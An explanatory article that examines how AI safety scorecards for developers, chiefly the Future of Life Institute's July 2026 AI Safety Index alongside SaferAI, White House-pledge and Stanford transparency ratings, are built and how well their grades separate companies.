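# Safety grades for AI developers and how well they tell companies apart

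## What are AI safety scorecards, and what does it mean for a grade to discriminate?

An AI safety scorecard is a published comparison that grades or scores several AI developers on their safety practices. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses US school letter grades, from A+ (4.3 points) down to F (0). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026. It graded nine companies, and none did better than a C+.

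Anthropic earned that C+ with a score of 2.66. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, Meta (1.32) got a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) each got a D-. Elon Musk's xAI (0.65), China's DeepSeek (0.47) and France's Mistral (0.33) failed. Seven outside experts read evidence on 37 indicators, each covering one practice, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. They then gave letter grades in six domains, or groups of indicators, and the institute averaged them.

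The Future of Life Institute describes the index as biannual, and its previous winter edition came out in December 2025. At the start of December 2026, the institute's home page still listed the July edition, so the July grades remain current.

A safety scorecard may give one company a C+ and another a C, or give three companies an F. How much a reader can learn from these grades about the differences between the companies depends on what the scorecard rates and how well its scale works.

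### The scorecards and their readers

Several scorecards are based wholly or partly on companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of a good framework as an if-then rule. If tests show that a model has reached a set level of risk, its safeguards must have reached a matching level of strength; otherwise, the company pauses development or deployment until they do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists further ingredients in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including tests that do not understate what a model can do, a timetable for those tests, and internal and external oversight. Five of the nine companies in the July index have published a framework, while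 Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not.

These frameworks now have some legal force. Companies that sign the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act must supply one to the EU AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

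Stelling and her co-authors wrote their paper at SaferAI, a research non-profit that almost exclusively rates frameworks. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, covers more of what developers do to avert catastrophic risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on pledges they made to the US government between 2023 and 2024. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades disclosure rather than safety itself.

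| Scorecard | Publisher | What it rates | Scale | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine developers | A+ to F (4.3 to 0) | July 2026, fourth edition |
| Framework ratings | SaferAI | Published safety frameworks | 0 to 100% | Updated July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Developers' work against catastrophic risk | Scores by company | Updated September 2025 |
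| White House commitments | Research paper | Delivery on voluntary pledges, 16 companies | 0 to 100% | August 2025 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford | Disclosure about models | 0 to 100 | First edition October 2023, second May 2024 |

This list is not complete. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) mentions an April 2026 assessment from UC Berkeley that compares four large developers with recommended practices for general-purpose AI. Other trackers rate models instead of companies. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on one that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) at the bottom. The two kinds of rating can disagree, because a company can have a thorough framework and still have a model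 that misbehaves.

Which companies are graded also affects how wide the spread of scores looks. The Future of Life Institute starts with the companies that have the most capable models on Arena, a public leaderboard, and includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for another round even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. Mistral joined in July 2026 and came last. The scores span 2.33 points across all nine companies but only 0.65 across the three leaders. Much of the spread therefore comes from companies about which the reviewers found little to assess.

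The institute wants the index to help policymakers and the public tell real safety measures from empty commitments, and to put reputational pressure on the companies. Stelling and colleagues expect framework ratings to be read more widely, by investors, campaigners, regulators who need to know whether a framework meets the law, and firms that build products on someone else's model and inherit its risks. eWeek recommends that corporate buyers use the index as a benchmark of how a vendor governs itself, but warns that the scores are not a certification of how safely any given model performs in production.

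Company staff also read the scorecards, and may have the most direct influence of any readers. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). He has an obvious interest in believing this. His evidence was that more than half of the companies now answer the survey, an improvement on the early days, although xAI had answered before and did not this time.

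### A class of five pupils

Most of the terms for judging a scale come from educational testing, and an invented example shows what they mean. Five pupils have studied arithmetic for a year. Their school knows exactly what share of the year's problems each pupil can solve, which no real teacher could know. The school gives them three tests of ten questions each, and a teacher also grades their handwriting for neatness.

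| Pupil | Problems the pupil can solve | Easy paper | Mixed paper | Hard paper | Neatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 75% | 10 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Chloe | 60% | 10 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Dev | 45% | 10 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Ella | 30% | 10 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Reliability is how far the marks would stay the same with another competent marker or on another day. The easy paper, which consists of sums like 3 + 4, is very reliable because every pupil scores 10 whether they take it on Monday or Thursday, and whichever of two teachers marks it. But it doesn't show which pupils are better at arithmetic. A head teacher who had only those results would wrongly conclude, every time, that Ana and Ella were equally good.

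(Psychometricians often use "reliability" for something stricter: the variation in marks that comes from real differences between pupils, divided by all the variation in marks. On the easy paper both quantities are zero, so the ratio has no value. Agreement between markers is the plainer sense, and it is the one at issue when people ask whether a different panel would have given Anthropic the same grade.)

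Discriminatory power is how well a scale separates people, or companies, that differ in what it is meant to measure. The mixed paper has it because its questions run from easy to difficult and each pupil gets stuck at a different point. The easy paper lacks it because of a ceiling effect: everyone scores at the top of the scale, so the marks can't show who could have solved harder problems. Many people found a similar fault in credit ratings after the 2008 crisis. The hard paper has a floor effect. It separates Ana, and just about separates Ben, from the rest, but Chloe, Dev and Ella all score zero, although Chloe can solve twice as many problems as Ella. A scale can therefore discriminate well at one end and not at all at the other.

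Validity is how far the marks reflect what they are supposed to measure. The neatness marks spread the class out, and two teachers might agree on them closely, but they are useless as a measure of arithmetic, since they rank Dev second and Ana fourth. A wide spread of grades therefore doesn't prove discriminatory power, because the spread has to follow the real differences.

Mistral's complaint about its F concerns validity. The company told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers decide how to fine-tune and deploy a model and can add the safety controls they need. The objection has some force for indicators such as whether a developer stops users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, since anyone who can download a model can retrain it. It has much less force for the indicators on whistleblowing or the safety framework, because a company can publish a policy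 on either whether or not it releases its model weights.

### Order, distance and adequacy

Readers may use a grade to learn which developers are better (order), by how much (distance), or whether any of them is good enough (adequacy). Even a reliable and valid scale can be good for one of these purposes and useless for the others, so it may be the wrong scale for a particular reader.

A list of the pupils from first to fifth gives their order perfectly, but it would look the same if Ana could solve 31% of the problems and the other four trailed her by a fraction of a point each. The easy paper shows neither order nor distance, but it is enough if the school only needs to know that every child can add single digits. The mixed paper gets the order right and the distances roughly right. Equal steps of 15 percentage points in what the pupils can do become steps of 2, 1, 1 and 2 marks. The mixed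 paper can't establish adequacy alone, because someone has to choose a pass mark. With a pass mark of 5, four pupils move up a year. If a stricter teacher takes two marks off every script, the order and the distances stay the same, but only Ana and Ben pass.

In the July index, the Existential Safety domain works much like a hard exam. It covers preparation for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities and escape control. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. These grades clearly show that reviewers found the companies' preparation inadequate, and they separate the top three from the rest, but they don't rank the six that failed. The reviewers' comments, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, suggest that those six are not equally unprepared. Reviewers noted with approval that Meta had begun to engage with these risks, yet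 it got the same F as Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, where they found little evidence of engagement or little credible strategy.

Anthropic's overall score is 1.64 points below the maximum, so for now the letter grades lose information at the bottom of the scale, not at the top.

Converting scores to letter grades distorts the differences between them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI a score of 2.31 and a C+ in December 2025. By July 2026 its score had fallen by 0.03 to 2.28, which lowered its grade to a C. Google DeepMind also had a C in July, although its score differed from OpenAI's by 0.27, nine times as much. Someone who reads only the letters would think that OpenAI had got noticeably worse and was now level with Google DeepMind. The scores support neither conclusion, and whether they can support any claim about differences this small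 depends on how reliable they are.

The scores in the White House study are better suited to a coarse comparison. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found that the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, all scored at least 66%, with a mean of 74.4%, while the other ten all scored 60% or less, with a mean of 40.7%. The two groups' scores do not overlap, which is strong evidence that the groups differ in whatever the study measures. The forum has also published technical reports intended partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, so some of the gap may reflect that help.

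Percentages give little help in judging whether companies' safety practices are adequate. The best framework in SaferAI's assessment scored 34%, roughly half what the weakest forum member scored for keeping its White House pledges, and the main reason is surely that the two assessments differ in difficulty. Stelling and colleagues themselves allow that low scores may be natural in so young a field. The AI Safety Index does aim to measure adequacy. Its reviewers work from descriptions of absolute standards, with no quota of good and bad grades, and the Future of Life Institute concludes that even the strongest companies remain far from meeting adequate expectations. That conclusion depends heavily on who sits on the panel. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns. A severe panel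 may well rank the companies correctly and still set the pass mark where others would not, and it also gives more companies the lowest grades. A reader who thinks the panel too severe has reason to discount the C+ as a verdict on Anthropic, but much less reason to doubt that Anthropic's practices are better than Mistral's.

Readers of scorecards need different things from the grades. A legislator deciding whether voluntary commitments are enough needs to know whether companies' safety practices are adequate, and can almost ignore the ranking. A company choosing a supplier mostly needs the ranking, and perhaps only a rough one. An engineer with job offers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind needs more from the scale than the other two readers do, because it has to show both how the three companies rank and how far apart they are, and their scores are within 0.65 points of each other.

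## How does the AI Safety Index turn evidence into a letter?

Seven reviewers gave the companies letter grades by domain. The Future of Life Institute converted those letters to numbers, averaged them twice and converted the result back into a letter. No formula links any single fact about a company to its grade. The 0.65-point gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind comes from the reviewers' grades.

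### What the reviewers read

Of the 37 indicators, 35 come from the December 2025 edition. The institute added two to the Current Harms domain, one on how companies respond to serious incidents involving their products and one on military use of AI. The domains differ a lot in size.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, outside testing, bug bounties |
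| Current Harms | 9 | Results on four sets of safety benchmarks, protection against harmful fine-tuning, watermarking, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company's framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling very capable AI, monitoring of models used in-house, safety research, support for outside researchers |
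| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy, treatment of staff who raise concerns |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions and behaviour rules for models, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, lobbying |

The institute consulted Arena's rankings on 11 April 2026 to select the companies. It collected evidence until 3 June, mostly on one flagship model per company, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The July grades don't reflect anything a company did after 3 June.

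Most of the evidence comes from public technical reports, policies, benchmark results and press investigations. To fill gaps, the institute emailed each company a survey of 34 questions, 16 of them on whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Companies could skip questions, and some answers gave little detail. Google DeepMind and Z.ai both replied that nothing had changed on whistleblowing since last year, which let them skip the rest of that section.

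The institute's staff arranged all this in six grading sheets, one per domain, listing the evidence on each company by indicator. The evidence takes different forms. For the EU's Code of Practice, the sheet records whether a company has signed, partly signed, declined or taken no public stance. For the quality of whistleblowing policies, it gives marks out of ten on dozens of provisions. OpenAI gets 10 for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days, and Anthropic gets 0. For tests of biological and chemical weapons risk, the entry for Claude Opus 4.7 runs to a page, covering attempts by nine biology and two chemistry experts to get dangerous help from the model, plus four other kinds of test. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read "Not Mentioned". A reviewer has to turn material like this into one letter per company.

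The sheets also quote related provisions from the EU code and from laws in California, New York and Illinois. The institute tells reviewers to treat these as reference points, not grading thresholds. A separate summary covers Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary pledges and respond more to binding rules and draft standards. The summary helps reviewers compare companies under different legal systems, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a grade reflects a company's own safety practice or its country's regulation. The institute says that Z.ai's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership".

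### Who gives the grades

Five of the seven reviewers are academics who work on AI itself: David Krueger (University of Montreal), Sharon Li (University of Wisconsin-Madison), Tegan Maharaj (HEC Montréal), Stuart Russell (UC Berkeley) and Yi Zeng (Renmin University of China). Robert Trager directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. All seven are volunteers, and the Future of Life Institute chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

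Six of them also served on the December panel of eight. Trager is new, while Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman have left. In a comment published with the July grades, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", which suggests that at least one member is strict.

Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute required grades from at least three panellists before it would average a domain. The July report doesn't restate that minimum or disclose who graded what. Reviewers are asked on their grading sheets to grade all nine companies in a domain, so a harsh reviewer should lower all nine companies' grades and leave their order much the same. Comparing one domain with another is riskier. Every company got its lowest letter, or tied for it, in Existential Safety, but this could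 be partly because the strictest reviewers graded that domain.

### From grades to a score

The institute converts each letter to a number on the US scale, where an A is 4.0, an A- is 3.7, a B+ is 3.3 and so on down to 0.7 for a D-. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains with equal weight. The last column below is calculated from the published domain letters and does not come from the institute.

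| Company | Score | Grade | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Average of letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 |
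| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 |

Anthropic's letters are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The two differ because the institute averages the exact domain scores, which it doesn't publish, and the letters only approximate them. For example, a domain average of 2.85 appears in the table as a B-, which is worth 2.7, but the extra 0.15 still counts towards the overall score.

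The institute can therefore see differences that the letters don't show. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ in Risk Assessment, yet the institute reports that OpenAI leads the domain. Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, even though its letters average lower than Alibaba Cloud's.

Mistral must also have received a passing grade from at least one reviewer in at least two of the five domains where its final grade was an F. Its overall score was 0.33. If every reviewer had failed it in all five domains, that score could not have exceeded 0.17, because its D- in the sixth means an average below 1.0 there.

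### Where one letter ends and the next begins

The Future of Life Institute publishes a number for each letter but no explicit rule for scores that fall between two of them. It evidently awards the highest letter whose value the score has reached, instead of rounding to the nearest. Anthropic scored 2.66 and got a C+, which is worth 2.3, although its score was closer to the 2.7 for a B-. All nine overall grades from July and all eight from December 2025 fit this rule. In December, Alibaba Cloud scored 0.98 and got a D- because a D starts at 1.0.

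Meta's grades show that the domain letters can't come from rounding to the nearest letter either. The highest average that would round to each of its letters is 1.85 for a C-, 1.5 for a D+, 0.85 for a D- and 0.35 for an F. Even if every domain average were at these maximums, Meta's overall score would be 1.26, below its published score of 1.32.

The institute rounds grades down, which is a common and acceptable practice in schools. If it rounded to the nearest grade instead, six of the nine companies would get a higher letter. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Only Mistral would still fail. This affects one of the institute's key findings, that inadequate safety is a global problem, for which it points to failing grades in the US, China and Europe. Without rounding down, xAI in the US and DeepSeek in China would not have Fs.

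The rule also gives a harsh reviewer more influence over the letter than a generous one. Suppose six reviewers give a company a B- in a domain and a seventh gives it a C+. The average is 2.64, so the company gets a C+. If the seventh gives a B instead, the average is 2.74 and the letter remains a B-. If all the other reviewers, however many there are, give a D-, a single F fails the company in that domain.

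The institute printed two different letters for OpenAI's 2.28 in its July report. Both tables have a C, as do the two-page summary and Axios's coverage, but the paragraph introducing the second table has a C+. The C is almost certainly the intended grade, because it fits the rule and the tables mark OpenAI as having fallen from the C+ it got in December. Rounding to the nearest grade would explain the C+, but it would also give Anthropic's 2.66 a B-, and the same paragraph lists Anthropic with a C+.

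On the index's web page, the Future of Life Institute lists values only for whole letters, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. Readers who want to check a grade such as a C+ or a D- need the finer scale in the full report.

### What the design gains and loses

The institute grades against absolute standards so that it can expect the same of every company, whatever its size or country. The standards are short. In Governance and Accountability, a B requires defined roles and accountability measures with minor gaps, while a C means basic mechanisms that are unclear or inconsistently applied. Reviewers have to decide when a gap is no longer minor. Reviewers can choose among thirteen grades, but the scales for this domain and for Information Sharing describe only five: A, B, C, D and F. No written standard therefore defines the difference between OpenAI's C in Governance and Google DeepMind's C-.

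Reviewers also decide how much each indicator counts within a domain. The institute wants experts to emphasise what they consider most critical. This is sensible because a company can have an excellent whistleblowing policy and a record of silencing staff, and a fixed formula might let the policy make up for the record. But the institute acknowledges that discretion can make grading less consistent, as the new indicator on military use shows. The institute says reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, even though the evidence also covered xAI, which is committed to military deployment "without ideological constraints". Other reviewers may have considered xAI's position without commenting on it. If they didn't, the same indicator counted against one company and not another.

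The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how far reviewers disagreed. Confidentiality lets academics be frank about companies that may fund their field or hire their students. The institute publishes some comments without names. One reviewer found Anthropic's plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate", but readers can't tell whether that reviewer gave it a D or an F.

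Averaging the six domains equally is simple, and it keeps the ten indicators in Information Sharing from outweighing the four in Existential Safety. But if reviewers treat all the indicators within a domain alike, each one in Governance makes up about 4.2% of the overall score, while each one in Information Sharing makes up about 1.7%. Some practices also count in more than one domain. For example, publishing a safety framework also counts toward the Information Sharing indicator on the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit.

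Weighting all domains equally also lets a company offset a poor plan for controlling advanced AI by being open about its products. Someone who thinks existential safety matters as much as all the other domains combined could give it half the weight and split the rest among them. Using the published letter grades, Anthropic's average would then fall from 2.55 to 2.05. It would still lead OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the weighting affects the leading companies' scores more than their order.

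### Two indicators that involve the rater

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern the Future of Life Institute's own activities. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other records whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute's December 2025 report describes the statement as "issued by FLI", but the definition in the July grading sheet calls it an open letter endorsed by a broad coalition and doesn't name the institute as its issuer.

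There is a case for both indicators, since answering a survey is a form of disclosure and the institute argues that endorsing the statement publicly commits a company to restraint. But the second indicator rewards agreement with the institute's own campaign, and a company could have excellent safety practices and still think a ban is bad policy.

Neither indicator can move a grade far unless reviewers give it unusual weight. If a reviewer weights the domain's ten indicators equally, each is worth a sixtieth of the overall score. Going from an F to an A+ on one indicator would add 0.43 points to the domain score and 0.07 to the overall score, and doing so on both would add 0.14 to the overall score. That is small compared with the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, but it could matter to a company just below a grade boundary, such as xAI, which didn't answer the survey and missed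 a D- by 0.05.

Answering the survey and signing the statement seem to have had little effect on the July grades. Z.ai answered the survey, and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only company leader listed as having signed the statement. Z.ai still got a D in Information Sharing, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which didn't answer the survey and had no leader listed as signing. Anthropic got a B+ even though nobody in its corporate leadership signed.

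The survey probably matters more for the evidence it adds in other domains. Meta, for instance, used it to describe its whistleblowing policy, which isn't public in full. A company that doesn't reply loses credit on the survey indicator and may leave reviewers with less to grade in other domains. Zhang's signature appears twice in the evidence, once under the statement and again under the indicator on whether leaders acknowledge extreme risks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were only 0.01 points apart, so either the survey or the signature could have decided which of them came fifth.

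## How do other scorecards rate the same developers, and do they agree?

The Future of Life Institute lets its reviewers decide how much each piece of evidence counts. Other raters write down more of those decisions in advance, which makes it easier to see why two scorecards disagree about a company. The scores differ widely. OpenAI gets 83% for keeping its pledges to the White House, but only 33% from SaferAI for its safety framework. The scorecards agree much more on which companies are ahead.

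### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues read only each company's safety framework. They leave out research papers and the technical reports that accompany new models, partly because large companies publish far more of these than small ones, and partly because a paper may describe something a company did once and then dropped. The 65 criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Within each heading, the researchers weight the criteria by how important they think each one is.

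A framework gets one of seven scores on each criterion: 0% for no mention of the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for a detailed approach with minor gaps, 90% for excellent provisions and 100% for exemplary ones. The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers think it takes more precision to tell no mention from a bare mention than to tell two middling efforts apart. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

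One criterion asks whether the company has an executive risk officer. Anthropic gets 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions on training and deploying models. It loses points because the framework doesn't make clear whether the officer makes those decisions or challenges the people who do. Eight of the twelve companies get 0%, including OpenAI. But OpenAI gets 90% on another criterion because it has a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and recommends what to do next. OpenAI gets only 50% on whether anyone can push back against management, because its leaders can decide without the group.

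One researcher scored the first three headings, a second scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. SaferAI publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so a reader who thinks Meta got too much credit can check the text behind the score. Readers can't do this with the AI Safety Index.

Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. The Emirati company G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped write, came third with 24%, followed by Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). These scores are for frameworks published by 2025. Anthropic's score, for example, is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

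### Scorecards built from yes-or-no questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* breaks eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats and whether it reports its model's limitations. The four authors answered yes only if they found public documentation from the company itself, dated 2024 or earlier, and they ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and all four discussed the rest.

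The scoring was deliberately generous. Because the pledges are vague, the authors accepted the minimum they thought public accountability required, even when a company's other conduct suggested the opposite. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Companies also passed all four questions on watermarking and provenance, worth 13% of the total, if they made no audio or visual models.

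OpenAI passed 25 of the 30 questions, or 83.3%. Anthropic got 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. Apple came last with 13.3%, and the mean was 53.3%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the files needed to copy a model, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average for this pledge as 17%, but the results section gives 22.9%. The second figure must be wrong, because with eleven companies at zero and none of the other five above 66.7%, the average can't exceed 20.8%.

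Stanford's index covers a wider range of subjects, many of which have little to do with catastrophic risk. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as where its training data came from and how much energy training used. The rest cover the model itself and what happens after release. The average score in this third edition, published in December 2025, was 40.69.

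The companies fell into three groups. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, with IBM scoring 95. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. The top three sell mainly to other businesses, which may well ask more questions about what they buy.

Some of the difference comes from effort. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that wrote their own transparency reports, including the three highest scorers. The Stanford team wrote reports for the other six and found that companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher. Anthropic is an exception, because it left its report to Stanford but still met almost every indicator that OpenAI met with a report of its own, as well as some that OpenAI missed. OpenAI did better only on bug bounties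 and on its policy for keeping and deleting data.

The Stanford index and the White House study share two authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, and the study's method comes from the index's first edition. Agreement between these two scorecards is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and SaferAI.

### Why 82% and 34% can both be the best score

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues made one of the first comparisons of this kind in 2023, before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They rated companies' safety statements against 42 practices the UK government had proposed, and the best company reached 82%. In SaferAI's ratings two years later, the best company reached 34%. This difference doesn't show that the leading company's safety policies got much worse.

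The raters chose different standards. The UK government wrote its list specifically for AI companies, when safety frameworks hardly existed. SaferAI took its criteria from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues call those criteria aspirational. Even when scorecards cover the same subject, their scoring rules can produce very different numbers. A company that has made a modest but real start on every item would score 100% on a yes-or-no scorecard with a low threshold, but 25% on SaferAI's.

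Scores also depend on what each scorecard measures. IBM got 95 out of 100 from Stanford but 53.3% in the White House study, even though both use yes-or-no questions. The scores differ because being open about training data, which Stanford scores, does little for a company's record on the White House pledges.

To show how much of a low score comes from a demanding standard, SaferAI takes the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each of its 65 criteria and combines these scores using the normal weights. The result, which it calls the peer ceiling, is 54%. A company at the median of 18% could therefore triple its score by copying provisions that other companies have already published. The remaining 46 percentage points are for things that no company in the group has promised.

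The peer ceiling is 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy the use of board committees and internal auditors from banks or airlines, but that perhaps nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks or decide how much of them to accept. If so, a company with a poor governance score has chosen not to do something that others know how to do, while a poor risk analysis score may partly reflect gaps in the science.

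The same calculation gives a peer ceiling of 97% for the White House study, because at least one company got a yes on 29 of the 30 questions. No company got a yes for supporting initiatives that help citizens understand AI. OpenAI reached 86% of the peer ceiling on that scorecard, and Anthropic reached 63% of the peer ceiling on SaferAI's. Comparing each score with what companies have actually done narrows the gap between the two from 49 percentage points to 23.

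The peer ceiling is made up of the best promises from different companies, so it may be higher than any one company could manage. A practice that suits NVIDIA may not suit Anthropic. Also, 16 of the 65 highest scores come only from companies outside the five that SaferAI counts as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). G42, for instance, got 90% for promising annual external audits. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that ambitious promises may be easier to make for companies under less pressure to carry them out.

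Even a company with the highest possible score might not be safe enough. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI tried to set a standard that didn't depend on what other companies were doing. They proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to guide the graders. Two criteria concern whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, three whether the company is likely to follow it, and two whether outsiders can check. A framework earns a C on a criterion if it covers the core of that criterion but the effort falls just short of what is needed given the stakes.

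Under this approach, a company could adopt every current best practice and still get a poor grade. Alaga and colleagues suggest that an ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone could formally verify that it was safe. Stelling and colleagues expect frameworks that score highly on their 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics too, but that is a guess until someone applies both to the same frameworks.

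Alaga and colleagues graded only five made-up frameworks as an illustration. At the time, just four companies had published real ones. They suggested that outside researchers could apply the rubric in surveys, auditors could apply it with access to confidential information, or graders could meet to discuss their reasons and then revise their grades. They also warned that graders might struggle to tell the six grades apart.

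### Do the scorecards put companies in the same order?

Rankings are better to compare than percentages, which aren't comparable across different rubrics. The AI Safety Index, SaferAI and Stanford all cover the same five companies. The White House study covers four of them, because xAI never signed the pledges.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI | White House pledges | Stanford group |
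|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80.0% | Middle |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83.3% | Middle |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the last two columns) | 2.01 | 20% | 76.7% | Middle |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 66.7% | Middle |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Did not sign | Bottom |

Kendall's tau is a common measure of agreement between two rankings. It is the number of company pairs that both scorecards rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It equals 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite rankings, and 0 for rankings that agree on half of the pairs.

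Five companies make ten pairs. The July index and SaferAI rank nine in the same order and differ only on Google DeepMind and Meta, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. In the December 2025 index, xAI was also ahead of Meta, which makes two disagreements and a tau of 0.6.

December is the fairer comparison by date, because SaferAI scored frameworks from 2025. The improvement by July came entirely from changes in the index, where Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In July, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with a framework that had more detail on identifying risks and on threat modelling (working out how a model could cause harm). SaferAI had already given Meta the highest risk modelling score of the twelve companies.

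Even a tau of 0.8 is weak statistical evidence when there are only five companies. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways. Five of those rankings match SaferAI's at least as closely as the July index does, and another five are equally close to its exact reverse. If one of the two rankings being compared were random, a tau at least this far from zero would therefore occur 10 times in 120, or about 8% of the time. For the December tau of 0.6, the figure is 28 in 120, or about 23%. Researchers usually look for less than 5%, which with five companies would require a perfect match or a perfect reversal. A reader who had predicted agreement beforehand could fairly ignore the reversals and halve these figures, which would bring July's to about 4%.

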